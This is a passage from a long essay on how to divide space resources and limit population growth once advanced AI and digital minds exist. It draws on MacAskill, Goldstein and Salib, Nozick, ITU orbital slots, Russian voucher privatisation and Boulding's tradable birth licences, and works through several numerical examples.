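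Singer's case is also easier because emission allowances renew every year, so governments can adjust the population figure if it turns out to be unfair. Redividing a star would mean taking part of it from someone.

### Whether copies count as one claimant

Minds that run as software also raise the question of what counts as one person. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can reproduce much faster than humans and live in many more environments. He points out that if digital beings had the same voting rights as humans, they would quickly hold almost all the votes. If land were divided equally among humans and digital beings, digital beings would quickly own almost all of it too, and much of the benefit would go to whoever produced the most of them. MacAskill leaves open whether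 society should treat uploads of human minds like humans or like other digital beings.

One solution is to give a person and all of their copies a single claim. If a woman makes 999 copies of herself before the count, the thousand of them split one share equally, so she gains nothing by copying herself.

Somebody would then have to define a copy. A test based on resemblance would miss some cases. Two copies may have less in common after 50 years apart than two sisters do, and a person could edit a copy until it no longer resembled the original, or build a new mind that shared all of her aims and none of her memories. A rule based on origin would be harder to evade, because every mind a claimant created after the base date would draw on that claimant's share, whatever the mind was like. A company that built a million minds would have to provide for them out of its owners' shares.

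Requiring an original and its copies to split one share protects the neighbours. But each copy in a group of a thousand may be as conscious as anyone else, and it never agreed to start life with a thousandth of a share. The group would also have to settle whether all its members decide how to use the land or only the original does.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's options for space

MacAskill thinks that if nobody agrees on a rule, space could well follow "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best method, but he doesn't claim to know what is. He asks whether an equal division should include future generations, past generations and digital people, and what to do about people who don't want a distant star system. He also asks how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and how much should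 belong to individuals instead of groups.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have also discussed common ownership, a ban on developing space, and equal shares for all present and future people, perhaps with limits on trade. Goldstein and Salib criticise these ideas in *Liberalism Forever* but acknowledge that MacAskill and Moorhouse did not endorse them.

Counting future people would defeat the purpose of a base date, which is to stop communities from gaining land by growing. The number of future people depends on what communities do after the division, so the community that produced the most would be entitled to the most land. Setting aside a fixed amount for future people and fixing each community's part of it in advance would avoid this, but people in fast-growing communities would then get smaller shares than people in slower-growing ones.

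### The AI 2040 space plan

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a rule for who gets a share. The scenario describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040, after which AI systems help governments plan the settlement of space. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group put the space plans in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, rather than the main text, because it worried that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

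According to readers who have described those documents, everyone receives a claim to space resources, which they can trade for property on Earth. A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also raises the possibility of releasing resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. It notes that the rule affects behaviour beforehand, because people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risks.

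One rough estimate puts the ordinary matter within reach at about 20 billion times that of the Milky Way. Divided equally among 8 billion people, each share would be about two and a half times the Milky Way's ordinary matter.

The altruism reserve is unusual because it tries to reward something useful before the division. The strength of the incentive depends on how many people qualify. Suppose the other 90% of resources went equally to 8 billion people. If a million people qualified for the reserve, each would receive about 900 times an ordinary share on top of their own. If 800 million qualified, they would roughly double their shares. A prize of 900 shares is large enough to attract people who are good at looking altruistic, so the judges would need evidence that nobody could have staged, such as sacrifices people made before they knew of any reward. Counting only good behaviour before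 a past base date would help for the same reason it helps with a head count, but it would also remove the incentive to behave better from now on.

Staged release has two advantages. Mistakes in one round affect only a tenth of the resources, and people can correct the rule before the next. It also leaves something for people born later. But the designers have to choose a date for counting claimants at each stage. If they count again at every release, the base-date problem returns, because communities have a century to grow before the next count. A community that quadruples in that time while its equally large neighbour stays the same would get 80% of the second tenth. If the designers use the original count every time, nobody gains by growing, but later people still inherit only through earlier ones. They still have to choose between rewarding growth and leaving out latecomers, though they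 can revisit that choice at each stage.

Another difficulty is protecting the unreleased resources from anyone who won't wait. One critic of the plan suggests releasing space in shells, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and leaving each further shell to a later civic process. Distance would help enforce this, since even a ship at nearly the speed of light needs 1,000 years to cross the first shell. But holders of the inner shell could still send ships early, with a head start on everyone else.

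### The objection to small and common shares

Goldstein and Salib argue that equal or common ownership would make people poorer. If a resource belongs to everyone, nobody has much reason to invest in it, because others can take what the investment produces. If it has very many separate owners, anyone who wants to use it has to bargain with all of them, and any owner can hold out for a higher price. They cite the legal scholar Michael Heller, who described empty shops in Moscow after communism that too many parties could block from being used, while traders sold goods from kiosks outside.

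Even small risks of refusal add up. If a project needs the consent of 100 owners who are each 99% likely to agree, it has a 37% chance of going ahead. With 1,000 owners, the chance is about one in 23,000.

Goldstein and Salib think clear, individual, medium-sized holdings usually work best, even if whoever arrives first gets them. They don't expect the first owners to dominate forever, since trade moves resources to the people who value them most. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a monopoly.

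Supporters of equal shares reply that an equal share need not be small. Two and a half galaxies is far more than a medium-sized holding, and an owner could develop most of it without asking anyone. If a project needs many owners, they could hold shares in a fund that owns the whole resource and decides by majority vote, much as shareholders jointly own a company. This prevents holdouts, although the owners then have to keep the fund's managers honest.

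If trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first, it should also do so after an equal division. Goldstein and Salib themselves cite the theorem that competitive markets can reach any efficient allocation from a suitable starting distribution. That leaves transaction costs as the only reason to prefer a few large owners. This argument is weaker if trade in the equal shares is limited, because owners couldn't freely combine their holdings.

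A market measures how much people value a resource by how much they will pay for it, and a community with a mission to expand may pay more than anyone else. A slow-growing community can accept that total wealth would be higher under a market and still think the resulting division of land unfair. Goldstein and Salib recognise that wealth and welfare can differ, and they would use taxes and transfers to reduce the gap, but this requires a government that can tax the owners of distant stars.

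Goldstein and Salib's historical examples also depend on newcomers who could work, invent and overtake an established company. If Astral Codex Ten is right that nobody will be able to get ahead by working, initial shares will matter much more than they did in Rockefeller's time. Goldstein and Salib are more convincing when they warn that dividing a single mine or star system among thousands of people would leave it idle.

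### Orbital slots

Countries have already combined reserved shares with first possession in space. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. Satellites in this orbit that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart, or their signals interfere. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, coordinates their positions and frequencies.

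For most satellite frequencies, priority depends on filing date. A government submits the details of a planned satellite network, and countries that file later have to avoid interfering with it. By the 1970s, many developing countries feared that richer ones would take the best orbital positions long before they themselves could afford a satellite. ITU conferences therefore reserved some frequencies and divided them in advance. Under a plan from 1988, every member state has an orbital position and enough capacity to serve its own territory, whether or not it has a satellite.

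The ITU's allotments are divided equally per community, and this handles latecomers fairly well, since a state that joins later can apply for its own allotment. The approach works because new states are rare and a country is unlikely to split in two to get a second orbital position, but voluntary communities would split much more easily.

Outside the reserved frequencies, countries began to compete by filing for networks instead of launching satellites. Filing costs far less than building a satellite, so governments filed for many networks that nobody had firm plans to launch, known in the industry as "paper satellites". In the late 1980s, the small Pacific kingdom of Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions, hoping to lease them to foreign operators, and gave up many of them after other members objected. In 2021, Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit.

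The ITU has responded by requiring more evidence that projects are real. Operators generally have seven years from filing to begin using a position. Since 2019, operators of large constellations in lower orbits have also had to launch a tenth of their satellites within two years of the end of that period, half within five years and all within seven. These rules make empty claims more expensive, but they also favour countries and companies that can launch quickly.

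Many of the reserved allotments have gone unused for years because the states that hold them lack the money or the customers for a satellite, the kind of waste that worries Goldstein and Salib. But those states still have an orbital position, which the filing queue could not have guaranteed. The ITU system is only a modest test of dividing resources in advance, since a state receives the use of a position and some frequencies, not ownership of a piece of space. The reserved shares also don't grow with population, so no country has gained one by having more children.

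### Dividing early or waiting

The strongest reason to divide resources early is that nobody yet knows who will win. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of getting decisively ahead through advanced AI. A deal would give each country 5,000 units, whereas without one the winner would have 10,000 and the loser 1.

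The paper assumes that both sides care about the order of magnitude of their holdings, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A chance p of getting 10,000 units, with 1 unit otherwise, is then worth as much as a guaranteed

10,000^p

At even odds, this comes to 100 units. A guaranteed 5,000 is fifty times as much, so both sides should want the deal.

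Equal division becomes harder to agree on as the likely winner becomes clearer. A side with a 92% chance of winning values its gamble at about 4,800 units and would still accept half. At 95%, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units, so the side would refuse half. An unequal deal could still suit both sides, because the weaker one would accept anything above 1.6 units. Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to offer anything.

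These gains are smaller for a community that wants as much land as possible and values every unit equally. At even odds, it values the gamble at slightly more than 5,000 units, so its only gain from the deal is the savings from not racing. With a 60% chance of winning, it would demand at least 6,000. Early deals therefore work best among parties who can be satisfied with less, which may not include the fastest-growing communities.

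Insurance can even help communities that want to expand. In one of the paper's examples, Beth pays Bill if space resources come into private ownership by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they don't. Beth gets more security, and Bill gets more of space on average. Both prefer this to no deal, but if many people made similar bargains, space would increasingly belong to people like Bill.

The case for waiting is that people don't know which resources will matter most or which digital minds deserve a share, and a bad rule could last for ages and bind people who never agreed to it. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the lands across the Atlantic between them while Columbus still believed he had reached Asia. Forethought's essay on governing probes also recommends delaying departures until people have thought carefully about the rules that each probe will carry.

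Waiting requires an agreement, because otherwise someone can start claiming resources in the meantime. MacAskill suggests restricting ownership of certain types or quantities of space resources, or requiring international approval before anyone uses them. These rules could take effect once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also add a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. But he expects the world not to wait, and thinks widespread settlement may arrive only a few years after people realise it is coming.

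As a compromise, MacAskill suggests commitments that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

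An expiry date weakens the insurance that makes an early deal attractive. If a division lasts 20 years, a country that expects to be far ahead by then can accept an equal share now and take more later, so its weaker partner is protected only for those 20 years.

Forethought and finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, recommend other safeguards. People would have to show that they understood a deal before signing it, they could stake only a limited fraction of their future resources, and there would be a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. In a comment on the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests settling only the general principles early and trusting wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. This would let the parties agree on equal treatment now and decide later whether copies count. But the people applying the principles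 would have to be independent of whichever side had pulled ahead by then, or they would interpret equal treatment in that side's favor.

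## What happens to shares after the division

The initial allocation determines what each community holds at the start. After that, a community that wants more than its share can buy land from one that would rather have something else.

Suppose two communities, Hazel and Rowan, are equally rich and each hold 500 of 1,000 units of land. Both earn 5% a year on everything they own. Hazel spends 3% of its wealth each year and reinvests 2%, while Rowan spends 4% and reinvests 1%, so Hazel's wealth grows one percentage point faster. If both keep the same fraction of their wealth in land, Rowan sells Hazel about 2.5 units, or 0.5% of Rowan's land, in the first year.

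By the share formula, Hazel holds 75% of the land after 110 years, 90% after 220 and 99% after 460. Every sale is voluntary, and Rowan grows richer throughout. After 220 years Rowan has 100 of its original 500 units of land, but the price of land has risen 45-fold, so its wealth is nine times what it was at the start. Hazel's wealth has grown 81-fold over the same period.

Hazel and Rowan earn the same return and differ only in how much they spend, so their shares would still change under equally good investment advice, which Astral Codex Ten expects to freeze everyone's share of wealth. Rowan could refuse to sell territory, but it consists of many households, and a household that sells keeps the whole price while everyone in Rowan bears the loss.

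Trade favours communities that save, which may not be the ones with the most children. The tenth community in the archipelago example ends up with a sixteenth as much land per person as its neighbours. It can buy more only if its members earn wages and save them. If machines do all the work, a large, poor community can't buy anyone out, but a small one that reinvests nearly everything can.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi examines an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell that this kind of growth could continue indefinitely. Today, extra machines become less useful once there are too few workers to run them. If robots can replace all workers, extra robots stay useful, so heavy savers keep earning good returns. Inequality then grows without limit, and the most patient investors end up owning galaxies. Thezvi points out that this also requires humans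 to still own most capital and make sensible decisions about it, governments to redistribute little, and everyone to respect property claims of any size.

### Whether trade breaks up large holdings

Goldstein and Salib expect trade to undo early concentration. They compare people who fear a permanent oligarchy with Karl Marx, who saw capital accumulating in the nineteenth century and predicted a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his day, and Goldstein and Salib say inequality is lower too. They credit markets and elected governments, which adjusted in ways nobody could have predicted in detail.

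Goldstein and Salib's mechanism works when someone else would pay more than the first owner. For example, a company that seized a valuable moon and used it badly would do better to sell it. But Hazel is the highest bidder every year for 220 years, so it ends up with nearly everything under the same mechanism. They also expect people who live for millennia to care more about distant outcomes. That would narrow the gap if Rowan spends more out of impatience, but not if it spends more because it values festivals and schools above land.

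MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that trade in space might stop altogether. If two communities both want as much land as possible, value every unit equally and don't mind when they get it, neither can gain land except at the other's expense, so an equal division between them would last. Trade erodes a division when one side wants land much more than the other does.

Goldstein and Salib reply that even two such communities can gain by specialising. One could develop engines while the other finds better ways to turn matter into computers, and both would benefit because every year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach. This is a good argument for trade, but the communities can trade designs and pay with what their land produces, without selling any of the land itself.

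### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick used a basketball player to argue that no fixed pattern of holdings can survive free exchange. The argument, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with whatever distribution of wealth you consider just, such as equal shares.
2. If it is just, people are entitled to what they hold, and that includes a right to spend it or give it away.
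3. Over a season, a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else.
4. Nobody else can complain, because everyone who stayed at home still has their original share.
5. If people move from a just distribution to a new one by voluntary steps, the new one is also just, even though it is unequal.
6. To restore equality, someone would have to stop people from paying Chamberlain or keep taking money back from him.

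Nozick concluded that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". In the example of Hazel and Rowan, the equal division matches Nozick's starting distribution, and each year's land sale matches a fan's 25-cent payment to watch Wilt Chamberlain.

The last step is correct as a prediction. A division of land lasts only if a rule limits sales or reverses their effects, or if nobody wants to trade. Whether such a rule is unjust depends on whether the earlier steps are correct, and critics have challenged several of them.

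Thomas Nagel (1975), in *Libertarianism without Foundations*, objects that the second step assumes what Nozick needs to prove. Someone who favours equal shares need not think that a just share comes with an unlimited right to transfer it. An allocation could give people the use of land and its produce without the right to sell the land, so a ban on sales would take nothing from them.

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977), G. A. Cohen disputes the fourth step. He argues that what people can do with their holdings depends on what others hold, so large fortunes give their owners power over bystanders. A household in Rowan that never sold a field is still affected when a neighbour owns nine tenths of the land.

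John Rawls accepted that many fair agreements can add up to an unfair result. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), he proposed leaving individual bargains alone and correcting their combined effects through general rules such as inheritance taxes. A tax whose rates people know in advance interferes with their plans much less than cancelling their purchases would.

Nozick himself accepted one limit on accumulation. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, or reach the same position by buying up every water hole. But the limit is weak, because it only forbids making people worse off than they would be in a world without private property. Rowan is nine times as rich as it was at the start, so it would have trouble claiming that Hazel had made it worse off in that sense.

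Another reply distinguishes things people use from claims that bind later generations. Rawls counted a right to personal property among the basic liberties, but not a right to own natural resources or to bequeath them. Chamberlain's fans spent pocket money on an evening out, whereas title to a star system excludes everyone born afterwards, none of whom agreed to the sale. I think this is the strongest reply, but it also counts against permanent equal shares, which bind later generations just as much. It better supports arrangements that people can revise, such as taxes and leases.

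### Rules about selling

The table applies five rules to Hazel and Rowan and assumes that neither changes its spending habits in response.

| Rule | Hazel's and Rowan's land after 220 years | Useful activity it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 900 and 100 | None |
| Sale after a 50-year wait | 900 and 100 | Early sales by people who need the money |
| Leases of up to 30 years, no sales | Each owns 500, but Hazel may use 900 | Building that takes more than 30 years to pay off |
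| A 1% yearly tax on wealth, shared equally | About 700 and 300 | Some saving and building |
| Inalienable shares | 500 and 500 | Permanent sales, swaps and mergers |

A waiting period gives people time to find out what their land is worth, but it doesn't slow Hazel's saving. After 50 years, Hazel has 62% of the combined wealth, so it can buy about 120 units as soon as sales begin, and it reaches 900 units on the same date as before.

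When the United States divided Native American reservations into individual plots under the General Allotment Act of 1887, it barred owners from selling for 25 years. From 1906, officials could lift the restriction early for owners they considered competent. By 1934, about two thirds of the allotted land had left Native hands. Many owners lost their land through fraud or unpaid taxes, which was much harsher than the voluntary trade between Hazel and Rowan. But the case shows how easily a government can shorten a waiting period when buyers want the land.

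**Expiring leases.** Under the biblical law of Leviticus, land returned to its original family every fiftieth year, and a buyer paid according to the number of harvests left until then, so every sale was in effect a lease. Historians doubt that anyone enforced this consistently. Under such a rule, Hazel could use most of the land as long as Rowan kept renewing the leases, and each new generation in Rowan could decide to take it back.

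Leases discourage tenants from building things that outlast the lease. If a workshop costs 100 and earns 10 a year, it takes ten years to recover the cost, even ignoring interest, so a tenant with five years left won't build it. The landlord can fix this by agreeing to pay for improvements when the lease ends. But then Rowan, as the landlord, might have to buy a whole city before it could get its land back.

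**Recurring taxes.** Suppose both communities pay 1% of their wealth each year into a fund and split the fund equally. As Hazel gets richer, it pays in more than it gets back, and its share of total wealth never exceeds 71%. At that share, for every 100 of combined wealth, Hazel pays 0.71 and gets back 0.5, and the loss of 0.21 cancels what it gains by saving more. A 2% tax would cap its share at about 62%.

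A tax lets all sales go ahead but makes saving less rewarding, so people build less. Taxing only land would avoid most of this, since a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, but Hazel could then keep accumulating everything else. If the fund pays every person the same amount, it rewards population growth, so the payments need a base date too.

Some designs would help Hazel. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl propose in *Radical Markets* (2018) that owners name a price for their property, pay tax on that price, and sell to anyone who offers it. This moves property to people who will use it well. But Rowan could no longer refuse to sell unless it named a price too high for Hazel and paid tax on that price every year.

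Goldstein and Salib think elected governments will keep redistributing, because most voters gain from it. But if Hazel's population also grows faster than Rowan's, Hazel will eventually have enough votes to abolish the tax.

An **inalienable share** is a holding that its owner may use but may not sell, pledge or give away. This is the only rule in the table that keeps both ownership and control at 500 units each, but it also blocks trades that would make nobody worse off. Hazel and Rowan could not swap two fields of equal value, even if each field were on the other owner's side of the river.

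Inheritance causes another problem by fragmenting ownership. On the Native American plots that stayed under federal restrictions, each generation divided ownership among its heirs. By the 1980s, one 40-acre plot had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The land was worth $8,000, and the government estimated that it cost $17,560 a year to administer. This case supports Goldstein and Salib's worry about fragmented ownership, although the original plots were a reasonable size. Communities could avoid this by holding land jointly, but then a member who left would have no land to take along.

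Inalienability doesn't stop Hazel from buying what Rowan's land produces. By buying all of it every year, Hazel can support a growing population on Rowan's resources without owning them. Selling the next thousand years' output in advance would amount to selling the land, so the rule also needs a maximum contract length. Under short contracts, Rowan can stop selling when the current contract ends.

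### The dispute over AI 2040

Under *AI 2040: Plan A*, people can trade their claims, so the wealthy would end up controlling a large part of space. The epilogue accepts this because even the poorest people would be rich by today's standards. The supplement on space governance considers a waiting period before people could sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

A critic of the scenario replies that letting people sell their shares is a design choice. Extra luxuries matter less and less to someone who already has plenty, but extra years of life may keep their value. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running for roughly a thousand times as long. The critic would therefore ban selling shares, using them as collateral, or signing thousand-year leases on them. US law already prevents people from selling their organs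 or signing away their Social Security benefits. The critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output home.

Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* is less worried, arguing that ordinary people would be fine even in the unlikely event that a few oligarchs owned everything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so the worst case might be owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. This may be right about living standards, although it relies on the owners' generosity. That generosity wouldn't help with variety, because the owners would still decide which ways of life got most of the space.

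Others doubt that buyers could afford to concentrate ownership of the shares. If all the reachable galaxies were worth as much as all the wealth on Earth, an average share of two and a half galaxies would cost about $60,000, and half of the shares would cost half of Earth's wealth. That limits how many shares can be sold at the start, but it gives less protection over 220 years of reinvestment. And $60,000 is several times what a typical adult owns, which would make many people glad to sell.

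### What happened to Russia's vouchers

The critic's main historical comparison is Russia's voucher privatisation. In this account, the government gave ordinary people tradable claims on state companies, which they mostly sold cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the economy.

The plan was certainly egalitarian. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* reports that about 144 million people received vouchers. Each voucher had a face value of around $25, and recipients had until July 1994 to buy shares in their own employer, bid for shares at public auctions, or put the voucher in an investment fund.

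As many as 80% of people planned to sell their vouchers, according to an informal newspaper poll cited in The Moscow Times' *Privatization Gets Off to Slow Start*, and officials urged them to wait until there was something to buy. By 1994, 30% had sold their vouchers, 46% had invested them, and 24% had given them away or not used them yet, according to the poll covered in The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*. Vouchers with a face value of 10,000 rubles were then trading for about 27,000, but prices in Russia had risen about ninefold in 1993 alone, so anyone who held on and then sold got very little.

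Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, as the critic says, but most did not sell, and investing did not protect them either. Some gave their vouchers to unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with an ownership share of only 5.7%, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds*. Workers and managers had a large advantage because at most firms they could buy a majority of the shares on favourable terms before the public could buy any. Supyan, in *Privatization in Russia*, concludes that people had equal vouchers but no effective way to use them, which led to abuses and mass disappointment.

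Some of the biggest fortunes also came from a later scheme without vouchers. In 1995, the government borrowed from a few banks and put up shares in major oil and metal companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks sold the shares in auctions they often controlled. The owners of Bank Menatep got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $309 million, a small fraction of what it was worth two years later.

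The outcome in Russia was very unequal. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that the richest Russians now receive at least as large a share of national income as the richest Americans do. They find that inequality rose much more in Russia than in China or the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe, and they connect this to Russia's overall approach to the transition. The Czech Republic also gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares they could sell, but in one survey 53% of participants had sold none of their shares. The ability to sell shares therefore can't explain Russia's unequal outcome on its own.

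A ban on selling vouchers would have helped the 30% who sold, but not people who trusted a dishonest fund or missed the deadline. Owners of inalienable space claims could face a similar problem. Most people will be unable to reach their galaxy, so they'll have to let a company develop it, and the terms of the contract will determine who gets most of the value.

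## Capping population and copying

The main argument for adding a growth cap is that a community's growth can leave its neighbours worse off even after land has been divided and nobody may sell it. The growing community has less land for each member, while its neighbours keep what they had. But its additional members can also draw public benefits, vote and compete for work.

### Why copying strains a fixed division

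Digital minds could create this problem in weeks, while human families need generations. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect manufacturers to keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

Suppose a public fund pays out 1,000,000 a year, divided equally among 1,000 people, so each gets 1,000. One of them is an upload who starts copying itself, doubling in number every day. After ten days there are 2,023 claimants, and each payment has fallen to 494. After twenty days there are more than a million claimants, each payment is less than 1, and the 999 people who never copied themselves share about a thousandth of the fund.

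Paying according to need would be worse for the humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life from the same energy, so a fund that tried to do the most good would give nearly everything to the digital minds. Copying could also push wages down to the cost of running a copy, since making another one is profitable as long as it earns more than that. Such a wage may be too low for a human to live on.

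Voting has the same weakness. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI had a vote and its maker could choose its political views, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. They suggest limiting AIs' combined share of the vote, excluding AIs that only follow their owner's orders, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce. They would put most of these rules in a constitution, because an ordinary majority could otherwise repeal them.

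Fixing benefits and votes at a base date, as with land, would prevent some of this without limiting any community's population. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give a separate reason for regulating reproduction: firms and states may create minds without the sympathy parents normally feel for a child. Some of those minds could have bad lives even if they placed no burden on anyone else.

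Shulman and Bostrom test such limits by asking whether we would accept them for humans in the same position. They argue that if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would restrict the machine's use, because some people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota.

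A bond protects public funds but does little to preserve variety. If a mind costs 10 a year to run and the interest rate is 5%, a bond of 200 supports it indefinitely. Somebody with a million could create 5,000 minds and somebody with 200 could create one, so the richest communities would do most of the copying.

### What a cap can count

Caps differ in what they limit. A per-person cap gives everyone the same allowance of children or copies, and a per-community cap limits each community's total membership. A third kind fixes the number of births in the whole society and lets people trade licences for them. A fourth limits the energy, matter or computing hardware a community may use, regardless of how many members it has.

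In the archipelago example, nine communities have two children per couple and the tenth has four. The table shows the tenth community's share of the population under the caps that count people, assuming that nobody changes community, everyone obeys, and the tenth community can afford every licence it wants.

| Cap | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 31% | 47% |
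| Two children per couple, no trading | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fixed membership per community | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fixed total births, tradable licences | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The last row is surprising because a cap on total population prevents overpopulation but speeds up expansionist selection. Suppose ten communities have 100 couples each, and the society issues 2,000 licences, or two per couple. The tenth community wants 400 children, so it buys 200 licences from its neighbours, who then have only 1,600 children. In the next generation, it has 200 of the 1,000 couples and wants 800 of the 2,000 licences. Without a cap, its neighbours would have gone on having two children per couple. With the cap, each extra birth in the tenth community means one fewer birth among its neighbours.

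The price would rise as sellers became scarce, so few real communities could keep buying for three generations. But Hazel bought Rowan's land through the same process, and a community that sees growth as a duty has a strong reason to keep paying.

A **per-person cap** without trading holds the shares steady. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed something close to it, with one birthright per person, so that a couple could have two children without buying more birthrights. The rule works for humans because they die; otherwise, two children per couple would add an equally large generation each time, and after ten generations the population would be eleven times as large.

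For uploads, a cap would have to limit how many minds may run at once. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer, more productive ones. A cap would add to that pressure unless the law also protected existing minds, because a community at its limit could make room for a new mind only by deleting an old one.

A **per-community cap** weakens the free movement that a free-association framework depends on. A community at its limit must either turn away newcomers, including people fleeing a bad neighboring community, or have fewer children to make room for them. A community can also split in two to get a second allowance, as it could to get a second share of land.

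A **cap on physical resources** avoids most of these problems. Inspectors can measure electricity more easily than they can decide whether a large AI system is one mind or a thousand. Neighbours lose nothing when a community adds minds within a fixed energy budget, as long as those minds bring no extra votes or benefits. But the new minds then bear the whole burden, and may have to live on very little.

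### Boulding's birth licences

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable licences to limit population while leaving each family free to choose. De la Croix and Gosseries (2006) reprint his plan in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*. On reaching adulthood, every girl would receive a certificate for the number of children that would keep the population constant, perhaps 2.2. The certificate would consist of "deci-child" units, and a woman would need ten for each legal child. She could buy more, inherit them, be given them, or sell those she didn't want.

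Suppose 100 women receive 21 units each and a birth takes ten units, which is enough in total for 210 births. Forty women want one child, forty want three and twenty want five, which makes 260 children. If units were free, buyers would want far more than sellers have, so the price rises until the women choose to have fifty fewer children. Suppose this happens at 500 per unit, or 5,000 per child.

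| Women | Children wanted | Children they have | Units each buys or sells | Money each pays or receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | Sells 11 | Receives 5,500 |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | Sells 1 | Receives 500 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Buys 9 | Pays 4,500 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | Buys 19 | Pays 9,500 |

The women have exactly 210 children between them. An equal, untradable allowance of two would have forced the last thirty women to have fewer children than they do here, and nobody would have received money for having only one. If the 100 women had wanted only 190 children, the units would have been worth nothing and the scheme would have constrained nobody, which Boulding thought would be the ideal situation.

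Other economists and demographers have since found gaps in the plan. David Heer noted that it controls births but not population, which also depends on deaths and migration. He suggested that the government buy licences from the public when it wanted fewer births, and buy enough to offset any unlicensed babies. He would also replace the units of a mother whose child died before 18. Herman Daly would issue units at birth and let people leave them to relatives, so a family that lost a daughter would inherit her licences.

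### Who gains and loses from trading licences

Boulding expected the rich to buy licences to have children from the poor. This would move money to the poor, while having large families would make the rich less rich. De la Croix and Gosseries find it easy to see why poorer people would have fewer children under the scheme, but not why richer people would have more.

Their model has two groups of households, skilled and unskilled. Raising a child takes a fixed fraction of a parent's time, so skilled parents lose more in wages. Unskilled parents therefore have more children and spend less on educating each one. Everyone receives the same allowance, so whether the poor gain depends on the price.

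A loose cap on births can be worse for the poor than a strict one. If licences are cheap, unskilled families go on having more children than their allowance covers and buy the extra licences from skilled families, so money flows from poor to rich. If licences are expensive enough, the price weighs more heavily on small incomes, and unskilled families cut back far enough to become sellers. Suppose unskilled couples would otherwise have four children and skilled couples two. With a loose cap of 2.8 children per couple, unskilled couples might have 3.7 and buy 0.9 of a licence per couple. With a strict cap of 1.5, they might have 1.4 and sell 0.1.

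De la Croix and Gosseries also consider governments that want more births. Couples who have fewer children than the target would have to buy exemptions from couples who have more, so money would flow to larger and usually poorer families. But they find that encouraging births lowers the next generation's average level of education, whereas limiting births raises it, since parents then have more to spend on each child.

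The effects on different countries depend on how the licences are first handed out. Giving countries licences in proportion to their existing birth rates would help poor countries even more than equal allowances, because their higher birth rates would give them more licences to sell. But it would also reward the countries that grew fastest before the scheme began, which is the base-date problem again.

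All of this comes from a model, since no country has tried the scheme. The model also leaves out communities with different beliefs about children. Suppose the tenth community in the archipelago is poor but believes it must have large families. It would buy licences from its neighbours at almost any price, so it would grow poorer and they would grow richer while its share of the population rose. A study of income inequality would show this as an improvement.

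### Bostrom's taxes and subsidies

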